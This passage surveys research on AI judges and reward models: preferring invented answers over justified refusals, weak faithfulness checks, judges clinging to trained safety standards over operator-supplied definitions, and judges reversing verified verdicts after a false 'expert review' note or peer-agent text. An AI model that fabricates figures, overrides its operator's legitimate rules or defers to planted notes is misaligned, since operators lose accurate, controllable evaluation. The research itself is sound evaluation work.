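One unanswerable question asks how many feet lower the largest lake in New Hampshire sits than Lake Kanasatka. The context gives the lakes' locations and sizes but not their elevations. One answer points this out and declines to give a number. The other also notes the gap, but then uses "typical" elevations of 504 and 510 feet to conclude that the difference is 6 feet. A judge should prefer the first answer because neither figure is in the context.

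A judge that always preferred a substantive answer would score 100% on answerable questions and 0% on unanswerable ones, so the two results must be read together. o1's scores of 96.0% and 48.4% show that it can tell the cases apart to some extent. But it still chose the invented answer on 46% of the unanswerable questions when the refusal came second, which was the order in which o1 did better overall.

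Xu and colleagues suspect that judges have a general preference for concrete, substantive answers, and training a model as a judge can strengthen it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.0% on answerable questions and 43.2% on unanswerable ones. Skywork-Critic-8B, a judge trained from that model, scored 60.8% and 12.0%. The average barely changed, from 35.6% to 36.4%, so the training mostly shifted the model's preference from refusals to answers. SFRJudge-8B, trained from the same base model, improved on average, but its accuracy on unanswerable questions still fell to 22.0%.

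This is probably because the training data contain few justified refusals. In ordinary chat data, an answer that declines a harmless request is usually the worse one, so a judge can learn to mark down refusals without learning when they are justified.

A prompt can push the preference too far the other way. When Xu and colleagues told the judges to consider only whether a refusal was valid, Llama-3.1-8B's scores went to 0.0% on answerable questions and 93.6% on unanswerable ones, which means it was choosing the refusal almost every time. This may be because the prompt explained when a refusal is correct but not when it is wrong. o1's scores barely changed, at 94.8% and 47.2%.

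### Why the judges fail

Perhaps the judges can assess each quality but fail to follow the order of the criteria. To test this, Xu and colleagues replaced the full order with the one criterion that mattered for each pair. o1's overall score rose from 55.3% to 63.1%, but nearly all of the gain came from conciseness, where its accuracy on questions rose from 15.3% to 64.3%. On the other six types of pair, its average rose by less than half a point. So o1 could recognise the more concise answer when told to judge conciseness, but being told to judge faithfulness hardly helped it find unsupported statements.

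Some correct verdicts were also based on the wrong criterion. GPT-4o classified whether the intended criterion was the main reason in the explanations that six judges gave for their correct verdicts. Counting only the verdicts given for the intended reason lowered consistent accuracy by about 20 points on average. The judges mostly gave the right reason on refusals and faithfulness, but often gave the wrong one on completeness and conciseness. These figures depend on GPT-4o classifying the explanations correctly.

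**Votes and repeated samples.** A majority vote among three judges rarely beat the best of the three, and taking ten samples from one judge had little effect. Voting works well when the voters are usually right and make different mistakes. A majority vote of three independent judges is right 90% of the time if each judge is right 80% of the time, but only 57% of the time if each is right 55% of the time. Sampling the same judge again doesn't remove a systematic preference, because most of the samples will share it.

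More elaborate prompts gave mixed results. When GPT-4o wrote criteria for each pair before judging, its score rose from 45.8% to 51.4%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 38.8% to 37.4% with the same method. Asking judges to decide whether each answer was faithful before comparing the answers changed little, although this is the step they most need to get right.

Xu and colleagues grouped the results of six strong judges by context length and answer length. Accuracy tended to fall as either increased, and answer length mattered more. Averaged equally across context lengths, consistent accuracy was about 54% for answers of up to 32 tokens and 28% for answers of more than 256 tokens. Averaged equally across answer lengths, it varied only between 38% and 51% from one context length to another.

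The effect of answer length is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Answers average 199 tokens in the question pairs where conciseness decides which answer is better, compared with 107 across the benchmark. Judges usually get those pairs wrong because they prefer the longer answer, which is a different problem from difficulty processing a long text.

### A small model that only checks support

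MiniCheck is a narrower model that estimates the probability that a document supports a piece of text. Xu and colleagues ran its 7-billion-parameter version on each answer separately and counted the answer with the higher probability as its choice. MiniCheck was right on 83.2% of the faithfulness pairs for questions and 70.4% of those for summaries.

These scores can't be compared directly with o1's 84.4% and 59.2%, because guessing would give MiniCheck 50%. With the better answer shown second, o1 scored 90.0% and 66.8%. By that comparison, MiniCheck was about 7 points behind on questions and 4 points ahead on summaries, which is impressive for such a small model.

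But MiniCheck chose the justified refusal on only 20.4% of unanswerable questions. An invented answer may repeat several facts from the document and add one that isn't there, whereas the document won't contain a passage stating that the elevations are missing. A support checker can therefore help a judge assess faithfulness, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether a question is answerable.

Checkers that score each answer alone also need a sensible threshold. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested RAGAS, a widely used metric that uses a language model to find unsupported statements, on 20 answers hand-labelled by the author. RAGAS, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, found something unsupported in all 20, including five that the author had labelled clean. Its results matched the author's labels on 15 answers, the same as a program that flags everything. No other threshold separated the clean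 answers from the rest.

### Scalar models and a benchmark that hardly needs its documents

ContextualJudgeBench mainly tests generative judges. Xu and colleagues report results for two scalar models in an appendix, but every figure for one of them is identical to DeepSeek-R1's, which looks like a copying error.

An earlier test set, *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), covered scalar models much more broadly. The paper tested 45 reward models on 1,485 pairs of answers based on retrieved documents. The models included scalar models, generative judges and implicit reward models, which score an answer by the probability they give to its text. Skywork-Critic-70B scored highest, at 78.3%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B, a scalar model, scored 74.5% overall and 82.9% on pairs that tested whether a model should decline to answer.

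Those results are weak evidence that scalar models handle refusals well, because the benchmark is a poor test of this. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues ran four scalar models on the same pairs with the documents removed. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 5 points, to between 64% and 70%. The models could judge most of the pairs they got right using only the question and the answers, so a good score is little evidence that a model checks the source.

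On ContextualJudgeBench, the same four models scored between 50.1% and 59.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Like the generative judges, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B favoured substantive answers. It preferred the justified refusal on 23.2% of unanswerable questions, far below chance. Its overall score of 59.7% is close to o1's average accuracy of about 62%.

### Learning from the answer instead of the source

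The usual explanation is that reward models learn from pairs that differ mainly in qualities of the response itself, such as tone and helpfulness. If the two answers alone are usually enough to tell which one people preferred, a model can do well in training without using the context.

In *Lost in the Context* (2025), Dou, Chen and colleagues looked for this shortcut in a scalar model trained on conversations. They deleted more and more of each conversation, starting from the beginning, and measured how often the model still picked the better reply. Removing 90% of the tokens lowered its accuracy only from 72.0% to 68.5%.

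This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the remaining 10% often contained the user's latest message, and the information needed to judge a reply tended to be near the end of the conversation. With 97% removed, accuracy fell to 61.8%, so the model did use some of the context. A few hand-edited examples give more direct evidence. In one, Dou and colleagues changed the context so that a good answer no longer fitted it, and the model's reward for that answer rose slightly, from 2.87 to 2.95.

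Their remedy, AttnRM, trains the model to pay more attention to the relevant parts of the context. Another language model first identifies those parts. The training loss is then, in simplified form,

loss = Bradley-Terry loss − β × attention + γ × unevenness,

where attention is the average attention score of the relevant tokens and unevenness is how much that score varies between them. The last term keeps the model from meeting the target by concentrating on a few tokens. The settings β and γ control how much each term counts.

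Average accuracy on four unfamiliar test sets rose only from 58.8% to 60.7%. The effect was larger when Dou and colleagues used the reward models to train other models. In summarisation, the model trained with AttnRM won 62% of comparisons against the one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 29%. In helpful conversation, it won 38% and lost 22%. It makes sense that summaries benefited most, since their quality depends directly on the source. But none of these tests isolates faithfulness, so they don't show that the reward model became better at spotting unsupported claims.

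### Training on pairs that need the source

Coman and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by changing the training pairs. They took real search queries with retrieved passages, had several models answer each query, and used DeepSeek-V3 to label the answers. For answerable queries, the preferred answer addressed the question and was supported by the passages, while the rejected one failed to do one or both. For unanswerable queries, the preferred answer was a refusal. These queries were fairly hard to recognise because the passages were often on topic and lacked only the key information.

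The team trained scalar models on 4,000 of these pairs. The table compares two of them with two Skywork models trained on 80,000 general pairs. All the figures are for ContextualJudgeBench, and guessing would give 50% for each.

| Scalar model | Refusal, answerable | Refusal, unanswerable | Faithfulness, questions | Faithfulness, summaries | Conciseness, questions | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
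| Skywork, 8B | 92.8% | 8.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% | 52.5% | 59.4% |
| Skywork, 27B | 88.8% | 23.2% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 43.5% | 59.7% |
| RAGferee, 7B | 92.8% | 66.4% | 85.2% | 66.8% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| RAGferee, 24B | 92.4% | 81.6% | 87.2% | 75.6% | 76.5% | 75.2% |

Accuracy on answerable questions stayed above 92%, so the improvement on unanswerable ones did not come from a general preference for refusals. Training on the same pairs also improved generative judges, not just scalar models, raising their consistent accuracy from 22–42% to 47–54%.

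When Coman and colleagues trained the scalar models without the passages, the models' scores fell to between 52% and 57%, about the same as those of the general models. They also stopped using factual support to choose the pairs, so the drop reflects both changes. Even so, preference data alone was not enough, and the training had to teach the models to use the source.

The explanation works better for refusals than for faithfulness. The 24-billion-parameter RAGferee model beat the larger Skywork model by 15.5 points overall, but almost three quarters of that lead came from unanswerable questions and concise answers to questions, and only about a fifth came from the two faithfulness categories. The general models already judged the faithfulness of answers to questions fairly well, and the best RAGferee model still got almost a quarter of the faithfulness pairs for summaries wrong. A model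 can learn from a few thousand examples that a refusal is sometimes the better answer, but it seems harder to teach a model to compare every statement in a summary with its source.

It is also unclear how widely the training transfers. On RAG-RewardBench, the RAGferee models scored 59% to 63% with the documents and 63% to 69% without them. The general scalar models did better with the documents. Coman and colleagues take this as further evidence that the benchmark doesn't really test grounding. They may be right, but their models learned from a single source of search queries and may also have struggled with unfamiliar tasks such as checking citations. They did not compare the training labels from DeepSeek-V3 with human judgements, so the reward models could have learned any systematic errors in those labels.

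### Newer models

The generative judges in the main ContextualJudgeBench results date from 2025 or earlier. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer open models on part of the benchmark. For most of these models, the preferred answer was the one to which the model gave the higher total log probability, and the model wrote no verdict.

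This method favours short answers. If tokens have an average log probability of −0.5, a 20-token answer scores −10 and a 100-token one scores −50. Qwen3.5-9B accordingly picked the more concise answer 78.6% of the time but the more complete one only 35.3% of the time. It also favoured the justified refusal on only 20% of unanswerable questions, but length doesn't explain that result, because the two answers to those questions are about equally long on average.

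Franzone and colleagues then trained several models on legal pairs and on ContextualJudgeBench's own training pairs. Ministral-8B improved from 56.8% to 72.7% overall and from 30% to 78% on unanswerable questions. On faithfulness, it rose from 74% to 80% for questions and stayed at 56.8% for summaries. As with RAGferee, refusals improved far more than faithfulness. But ContextualJudgeBench takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different data sets, so a model trained on its pairs could partly learn to tell the data sets apart. RAGferee's gain on refusals is more convincing because its training data are separate from the benchmark.

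The legal pairs also show that building pairs around a document doesn't remove every shortcut. Justified refusals averaged 12 tokens, while the answers ranked below them averaged 104, so a model could tell them apart by length alone. Training on the original legal pairs raised Ministral-8B's accuracy on the legal test by only 2.6 points. Training on pairs rewritten to balance answer lengths raised it by 22.5 points. The test pairs had been rewritten in a similar way, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

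To check their labels, Franzone and colleagues had four newer generative judges, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4, assess the same 2,400 legal answers. The judges agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was a refusal. They agreed 84.3% of the time on whether the context supported an answer. Most answers were well supported, so chance alone would have produced 74.7% agreement, and Fleiss' κ was only 0.38.

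Such disagreement can change which system looks more faithful. In a pilot with 30 questions that the supplied material only partly covered, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* compared the answers of two models. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, one model scored 0.10 higher for keeping to the material. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference was −0.02, too small to tell the models apart. Sonnet found many more claims that went beyond the material in both models' answers, so Haiku had probably missed many. Neither this pilot nor the tests of small open models shows how the strongest judges of late 2026 would do on ContextualJudgeBench.

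## Ignoring supplied rules and reacting to irrelevant context

A judge's prompt often contains more than a request, an answer and a source document. An operator may add rules that define the verdict, and an automated pipeline may add material that should not affect it, such as an earlier reviewer's score. Two 2026 experiments, both using pointwise judging, test these cases. In the first, experimenters changed the definition of safety, but judges mostly kept applying a familiar one. In the second, judges rated the same answer differently when the prompt included what other AI agents had written.

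### Changing the definition of safety

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges whether requests to a chatbot were safe. Ten were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 70B. The other three were Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which their developers trained to detect unsafe content. The largest of the team's own test sets had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese.

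The standard definition covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. A request is unsafe if it concerns one of these topics and has high severity. Neutral information generally has low severity and is safe. Human annotators recorded topic and severity separately, so the team could change the rule and work out the new correct labels from the existing annotations.

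They wrote two variants. In the first, everything about self-harm counts as safe and everything about sex counts as unsafe. In the second, any mention of the five topics counts as unsafe, even if it is neutral.

The topic of "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" is self-harm, and its severity is low because it is a request for help. It is safe under the standard definition but unsafe under the second variant. A judge that interprets the request correctly but applies the standard it learned in training will label it safe in both cases and be wrong in the second.

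On average, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts under the variants, although the new labels required changes to more than 15%. This comparison may exaggerate the problem because the safe requests in this set closely resemble unsafe ones. A judge that had already marked a neutral request as unsafe by mistake would not need to change its verdict under the stricter rule.

Accuracy doesn't have this weakness, and it also fell. Alloula and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe items and the accuracy on unsafe items, so guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy was 67.2% under the standard definition, 57.5% under the first variant and 54.1% under the second.

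### Separating the rule from the judge's training

To test whether the judges were simply bad at following definitions, the team first removed the definition. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points, so the judges did about as well using what they had learned in training as they did with the standard definition. Most tests of safety judges use definitions close to what the judges learned in training, so a judge can pass them without using the supplied definition.

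The team then tried an absurd rule under which only ball sports are unsafe. On 240 texts about ball sports, other sports and unrelated subjects, most judges were more than 95% accurate, so they could follow a new rule when it had nothing to do with their safety training. Llama Guard and Nemotron did much worse. The team also applied the rule to the 779 requests, all of which are safe under it. Most judges again did well, but the Claude models and the small Tiny Aya model got 15% to 45% wrong.

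In a third test, the judges sorted requests into "Category 1" and "Category 2" under the same definitions, with no mention of safety. They changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to the variants. Under the first variant, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 68.1%, about the same as under the standard definition.

With neutral labels, accuracy on the second variant rose only from 54.1% to 55.9%, and it fell from 68.4% to 49.4% when the judges assessed the chatbot's reply as well as the request. The judges changed more verdicts, but not always the right ones. The neutral prompt also assigns each kind of content directly to a category, while the safety prompt first assigns a severity and then turns that into a verdict. This clearer wording may explain some of the improvement, but the ball-sports result is hard to explain unless safety training itself makes these judges less responsive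 to new safety rules.

### When judges do follow new information

Judges follow some policy changes more readily. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges records of AI agents at work and either a strict or a lenient version of a safety policy. Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 59% for GPT-5.6-sol and 70.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Nearly all the changes were from unsafe to safe, the correct direction for a more lenient policy.

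These judges clearly used the policy, but the direction of the changes doesn't show that they changed the right verdicts. A judge that became more lenient about everything would also change verdicts only from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues drew their items from a pool in which human annotators' strict and lenient labels differed for half the items. If the 200 items in this test had the same proportion, about 100 verdicts should have changed, but DeepSeek changed 141 and Haiku changed 64.

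The two experiments used different material, judges and policies, so it isn't certain why one found rigid judges and the other flexible ones. One plausible reason is that relaxing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations" leaves the judge's concept of a violation intact, while Alloula and colleagues asked for stranger changes, such as treating a request for help as unsafe.

Judges can also learn facts from their prompts. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, close to the training cutoff of many of the judges. For example, "learn Chinese" is an insult for athletes who play badly, implying that they will end up in a Chinese league. Explaining the new term raised the judges' average F1 score, which penalises both missed unsafe requests and false alarms, by 0.06. Explanations taken from other requests made little difference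 to the average score. However, changes in individual verdicts can cancel out in the average, and the judges that changed more verdicts after relevant explanations also tended to change more after irrelevant ones.

### Showing the judge what other agents wrote

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, studied the opposite failure, in which a judge reacts to irrelevant context. In some systems, several AI agents answer a question and revise their answers after reading one another's. If a judge reads the whole exchange and gives the final answer a low rating, the other agents may have made the answer worse, or their messages may have influenced the judge.

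To separate the two effects, the team had one agent answer a question alone and then answer it again. Before the second attempt, the agent saw either nothing new or the views of six named people, whose statements the team had written. The six either all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. Each version of the second attempt followed the same first answer, so differences between the revised answers show how the six people's views affected the agent.

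Wrong peers had a large effect on the agent's answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a separate classifier estimated the probability that the agent's answer supported the chosen wrong claim. The average rose from 14.2% without peers to 32.6% when all the peers were wrong, while correct peers lowered it only to 9.0%.

For the second comparison, each judge rated the same revised answer twice for truthfulness, from 1 to 5. In the blind condition, it received only the question and the answer. In the informed condition, it also received the six peer statements. Because the answer was identical, a systematic difference in the ratings must come from the judge.

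The judges differ in how strictly they grade, so Guerra and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings:

rating tendency = α × (answer quality − β) + γ × d.

α is how strongly a judge responds to quality, and β is its severity. The last term applies only in the informed condition, where d is 1 if all the peers are correct, 0 if they are split and −1 if all are wrong. The result is in log-odds, so γ is not a number of rating points. For an answer with a 50% chance of a 4 or 5 in the blind condition, the table shows what that chance becomes in the informed condition, given each judge's γ on TruthfulQA.

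| Judge | γ | Chance of a 4 or 5, all peers correct | Chance of a 4 or 5, all peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.637 | 65% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.008 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | −0.096 | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.172 | 46% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.237 | 44% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.327 | 42% | 58% |

The two GPT judges come from separate fits of the model, so their figures are only roughly comparable with the others. Wrong peers would seem to damage answers more than the blind ratings suggest with Mistral as the informed judge, and less with Gemma. A judge's lean can also change with the question set. Qwen had no clear lean on TruthfulQA but a γ of +0.26 and +0.46 on the two other question sets.

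The model can't detect whether a judge is following the peers, because it doesn't account for whether the answer agrees with them. If all the peers are wrong and a judge trusts them, the judge should raise its rating of an answer that adopted their claim and lower its rating of one that didn't. These effects could cancel out and leave γ near zero, so Qwen may be less steady on TruthfulQA than it looks. Estimating γ separately for answers that agreed and disagreed with the peers would have been more informative.

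### Earlier scores and reviews

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a random "prior score" below 4. The average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B. With a pass mark of 4, Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

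The judges didn't know that the score was random, and a real reviewer's low score would be some evidence that a text is weak. But the texts had not changed, and an operator who asks for a second opinion usually wants an independent one. In a follow-up test on one model and one task, warning the judge to disregard the metadata did not reduce the overall effect.

Such hints can sway a judge even when it can check the facts itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges tools to inspect the work of AI agents, for example by querying a database or running code. They added a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still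 failed the work.

The judges included Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, so this weakness isn't limited to small or old models. A panel of three models attributed 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful changes to deference, meaning that the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note.

When Sonnet was told not to trust earlier reviews, the share of its correct verdicts that the note changed to wrong ones fell from 18% to 5%. The share of its wrong verdicts that the note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. Because the note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, these rates imply that the instruction raises overall accuracy only if the judge is right more than about 58% of the time without the note. Most judges worth using should be that accurate, but an operator with a weak judge and good reviewers might be better off without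 the instruction.

### Checking judges against answers of known quality

Guerra and colleagues also checked whether their judges' ratings measured truthfulness. The four small open models rated a correct and a wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions, once with a reference answer and once without.

| | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
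| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Difference | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

The reference more than doubled the difference, but this test was unusually easy. The correct answer being judged came from the same answer key as the reference, so a judge could succeed by matching the two. The instructions also changed, from rating truthfulness to rating agreement with the reference. The gain would probably be smaller for longer answers that express the same facts in other words. The ratings without a reference are more relevant to the main experiment, where judges had no reference, and they show that these judges often failed to recognise a correct answer.

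A reference also doesn't help if the judge overrides it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference supplied. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, when marking every answer wrong would have scored 50%. Across the judges, accuracy dropped most when an answer matched the substituted reference and should have passed.

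When the replacement matched what the judge would have answered, accuracy hardly fell. The judges could therefore do the task, but failed when the reference conflicted with what they had learned. GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o, losing at most 2.8 points on any question set, so stronger models may have largely overcome this problem.

### When fixed standards are useful

There is a reasonable case for a judge that doesn't adapt to everything in its prompt. The first variant of the safety definition classifies even requests that promote self-harm as safe, and many developers would want a judge to reject that rule. A reference answer can be wrong, and it is useful if the judge detects the error. Fixed standards also make results comparable across systems and over time. Alloula and colleagues accept part of this argument and warn that a more adaptable judge is also more vulnerable to false or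 irrelevant information.

The argument fails when the operator has a legitimate reason to use a different rule. A news archive needs to allow descriptions of violence that a children's app should block. If the judge applies its own standard to both, its verdicts will be consistent but wrong for at least one of them. The operator may not notice, because the verdicts look normal. A judge that reported when it was rejecting a rule would be much safer. Fixed standards also fail when facts have changed since the judge was trained, because it may mark an up-to-date answer as wrong.

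A judge that ignores a new rule may still react to irrelevant material. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least responsive judges when Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of safety, yet it had the largest shift in points when Kapetanovic and colleagues added a random score. The two tasks differ, so the comparison is loose.

Adding context to a prompt therefore doesn't ensure that the judge will use it, or use it only where it is relevant. An operator has to test for both failures, first by changing the rule on items where this should change the verdict, and then by adding irrelevant material to items where the verdict should stay the same. The second test isn't enough on its own, because a judge that never changes its verdict would pass it.

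## Judging long answers

The tests of long contexts lengthened the supplied material, but chatbots also write long answers. Their reports, stories and worked solutions can run to thousands of tokens, and two such texts may differ in only a few places that matter. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 scalar and generative models on answers averaging about 3,000 tokens. The best models of both kinds were correct about three quarters of the time. Generative judges did much worse when they had to score each answer separately, mainly because they gave several answers the same score.

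### Five kinds of long answer

The benchmark has roughly 230 to 460 requests for each of five tasks. In four of the tasks, the judge must pick the best of four answers. In the fifth, mathematical reasoning, it chooses between a correct and an incorrect solution.

| Task | Average length, preferred answer | Average length, rejected answers | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 1,463 tokens | 1,013 tokens | 25% |
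| Questions with retrieved documents | 995 | 640 | 25% |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | 25% |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | 25% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 | 50% |

The mathematics task accounts for much of the length. In the other four tasks, preferred answers average about 2,000 tokens and rejected ones about 1,500, and a few answers are only 200 tokens long.

Huang and colleagues could check which mathematics solutions were correct, but they relied on generative models for the other tasks. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each request and scored the answers against them. The team then picked a preferred answer and three that had scored lower, and kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the preferred answer better than each of the others.

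### Scalar and generative models nearly level

The table shows eight of the 22 models in the ranking, all from 2024 or 2025. The generative judges saw all the answers to a request together and chose one. Random guessing would score about 32% overall.

| Model | Kind | Overall | Open questions | Retrieved documents | Chat | Writing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | Scalar | 74.9% | 87.5% | 57.3% | 72.8% | 78.6% | 78.7% |
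| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 74.6% | 58.0% | 70.6% | 80.5% | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 74.4% | 57.1% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 74.4% | 59.7% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 81.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 73.6% | 58.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% | 72.2% | 90.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 71.5% | 85.9% | 57.7% | 74.9% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
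| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 71.5% | 54.0% | 74.5% | 72.5% | 78.8% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 60.9% | 46.5% | 59.6% | 59.1% | 56.9% | 73.1% |

With this many requests, a score near 75% has a sampling error of about 2 points either way, so the order of the top few models means very little.

The small Skywork model's first place is also doubtful. It depends on a score of 87.5% on open questions, where its 8-billion-parameter sibling scored 85.9% and the other 20 models scored between 46.5% and 61.1%. Those 20 scores all correspond to a whole number of correct choices out of 226, but the two Skywork scores don't, so the Skywork models may have judged a different set of questions. If the smaller one had scored 60% on this task, its overall score would be about 71%. The two kinds of model would still be nearly tied, because a 70-billion-parameter scalar model also reached 74.4%.

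Huang and colleagues conclude that scalar models do better overall. Scalar models do fill most of the high positions in the ranking, but they also make up 16 of its 22 models. It seems safer to say that scalar models with 8 to 70 billion parameters matched or came close to the strongest general-purpose models tested.

Reasoning is the exception. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the correct solution 90.2% of the time, 11.5 percentage points above the best scalar model. Huang and colleagues attribute this lead to the reasoning that a generative judge can write before its verdict. The lead was much smaller for the other generative judges, and GPT-4.1 did no better than the small Skywork model. The remaining scalar models scored between 65% and 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

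### What the labels may reward

Since generative models produced most of the labels, the benchmark may favour judges with similar preferences. GPT-4o supplied the original scores but gained no obvious advantage. When it chose among the answers directly, it ranked last of the 22 models and matched the label on fewer than half of the open questions. The labels could still be wrong. GPT-4o may judge differently when it has a list of weighted criteria, in which case the labels depend on criteria that no person checked.

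The preferred answers are also longer, by 33% to 55% on average in the four tasks with model-made labels. Huang and colleagues reasonably reply that detail is valuable in long answers, but a judge that simply favours length could also score well. A baseline that always picked the longest answer would show how well. In mathematics, the preferred solutions are only 5% longer, so length helps much less, and scalar models do worse relative to chance there than on most other tasks. This is consistent with those models relying on length, though mathematics is also harder to judge without working through the problem.

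### Planting an error in a long answer

Comparing tasks can't separate the effect of length from the effect of subject matter, so Huang and colleagues built a second test in which they controlled the difference between the answers:

1. They took 100 requests from the benchmark, leaving out mathematics, where an inserted error would disrupt the argument.
2. Gemini 2.5 answered each request at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.
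3. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of the answer.
4. They inserted a similar but true or harmless passage at the same point in another copy, so that the judge couldn't succeed merely by noticing an interruption.
5. They repeated this at different points, with one insertion for every 1,000 tokens of length.

The test has 7,200 pairs, which matches 100 requests × 2 kinds of error × 36 combinations of length and position (1 + 2 + … + 8), so each pair probably contains a single error. If so, a judge reading an 8,000-token answer would have to find one bad passage in eight times as much text as in a 1,000-token answer.

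GPT-4o was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally became less accurate as answers got longer. It was better at catching errors near the beginning or end than in the middle. Earlier research had found the same pattern when models search long documents. The scalar model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, lost much less accuracy as answers got longer. Its accuracy also depended on where the error was, and was highest when the error was near the end.

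Huang and colleagues suggest that this comes from training. The two texts in a preference pair begin with the same request and differ only afterwards, so the model learns to concentrate on the later part. This explains why the model would attend to the answer more than the request, but it is less clear why the model would neglect the beginning of the answer. Another possible cause is that a scalar model usually computes its score from the last token, where recent text may have more influence.

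The test covers only one model of each kind, and both date from 2024. GPT-4o also wrote the false statements it later had to detect, which may have made them harder for it to recognise. The results show that two judges can miss different problems in the same answers, but not that all generative judges or all scalar models behave this way.

Qwen3-8B, a somewhat newer generative judge, was also sensitive to the position of errors. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) added false statements to the reasoning that accompanied an answer. In one condition, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.0% of answers when the false statements came first and 86.0% when they came last. Early errors therefore influenced it more than late ones, whereas GPT-4o had caught errors well at both ends. Adding more false statements had no consistent effect.

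### The length of the training examples

Training generative judges on longer answers might help them if they struggle with long ones. Huang and colleagues made 30,000 preference pairs, divided them into four groups by answer length, and trained scalar and generative models on each group. They got the requests through instruction back-translation, in which a model reads an existing text and writes a request that the text would answer.

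The scalar models were about equally accurate on the benchmark whichever group they were trained on. The generative models tended to do better after training on longer answers, and those built on Qwen did much better than those built on Llama. The groups may also differ in subject or difficulty, so length may not be the cause. The result for scalar models agrees with Tang and colleagues, who found that extra training brought only small gains for long contexts.

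### When answers get the same score

Every generative model that Huang and colleagues tested both ways did worse overall when it scored the answers one at a time.

| Judge | Choosing among the answers | Scoring each answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0% | 29.2% |
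| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 41.1% |

Much of the drop comes from the scoring rule, which counts a tie for the top score as wrong. Suppose a judge scores four answers 9, 9, 7 and 6, and the preferred answer is one of the 9s. Breaking the tie at random would pick it half the time, but the benchmark gives no credit. A judge that gave every answer the same score would get 0%, while choosing at random would get 25%. This is how Claude 3.5 Sonnet could score only 6.8% on questions with retrieved documents. Scalar models rarely have this problem because their scores are decimals that almost never tie.

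The 58.9% average reported for Claude Opus 4 is lower than all five of its task scores (66.4%, 71.8%, 82.5%, 80.0% and 66.4%), so either the average or at least one task score is wrong. Weighted by task size, the five scores average about 73%. If they are correct, Opus lost only about a point by scoring answers separately, and was better at judging open questions and chat that way.

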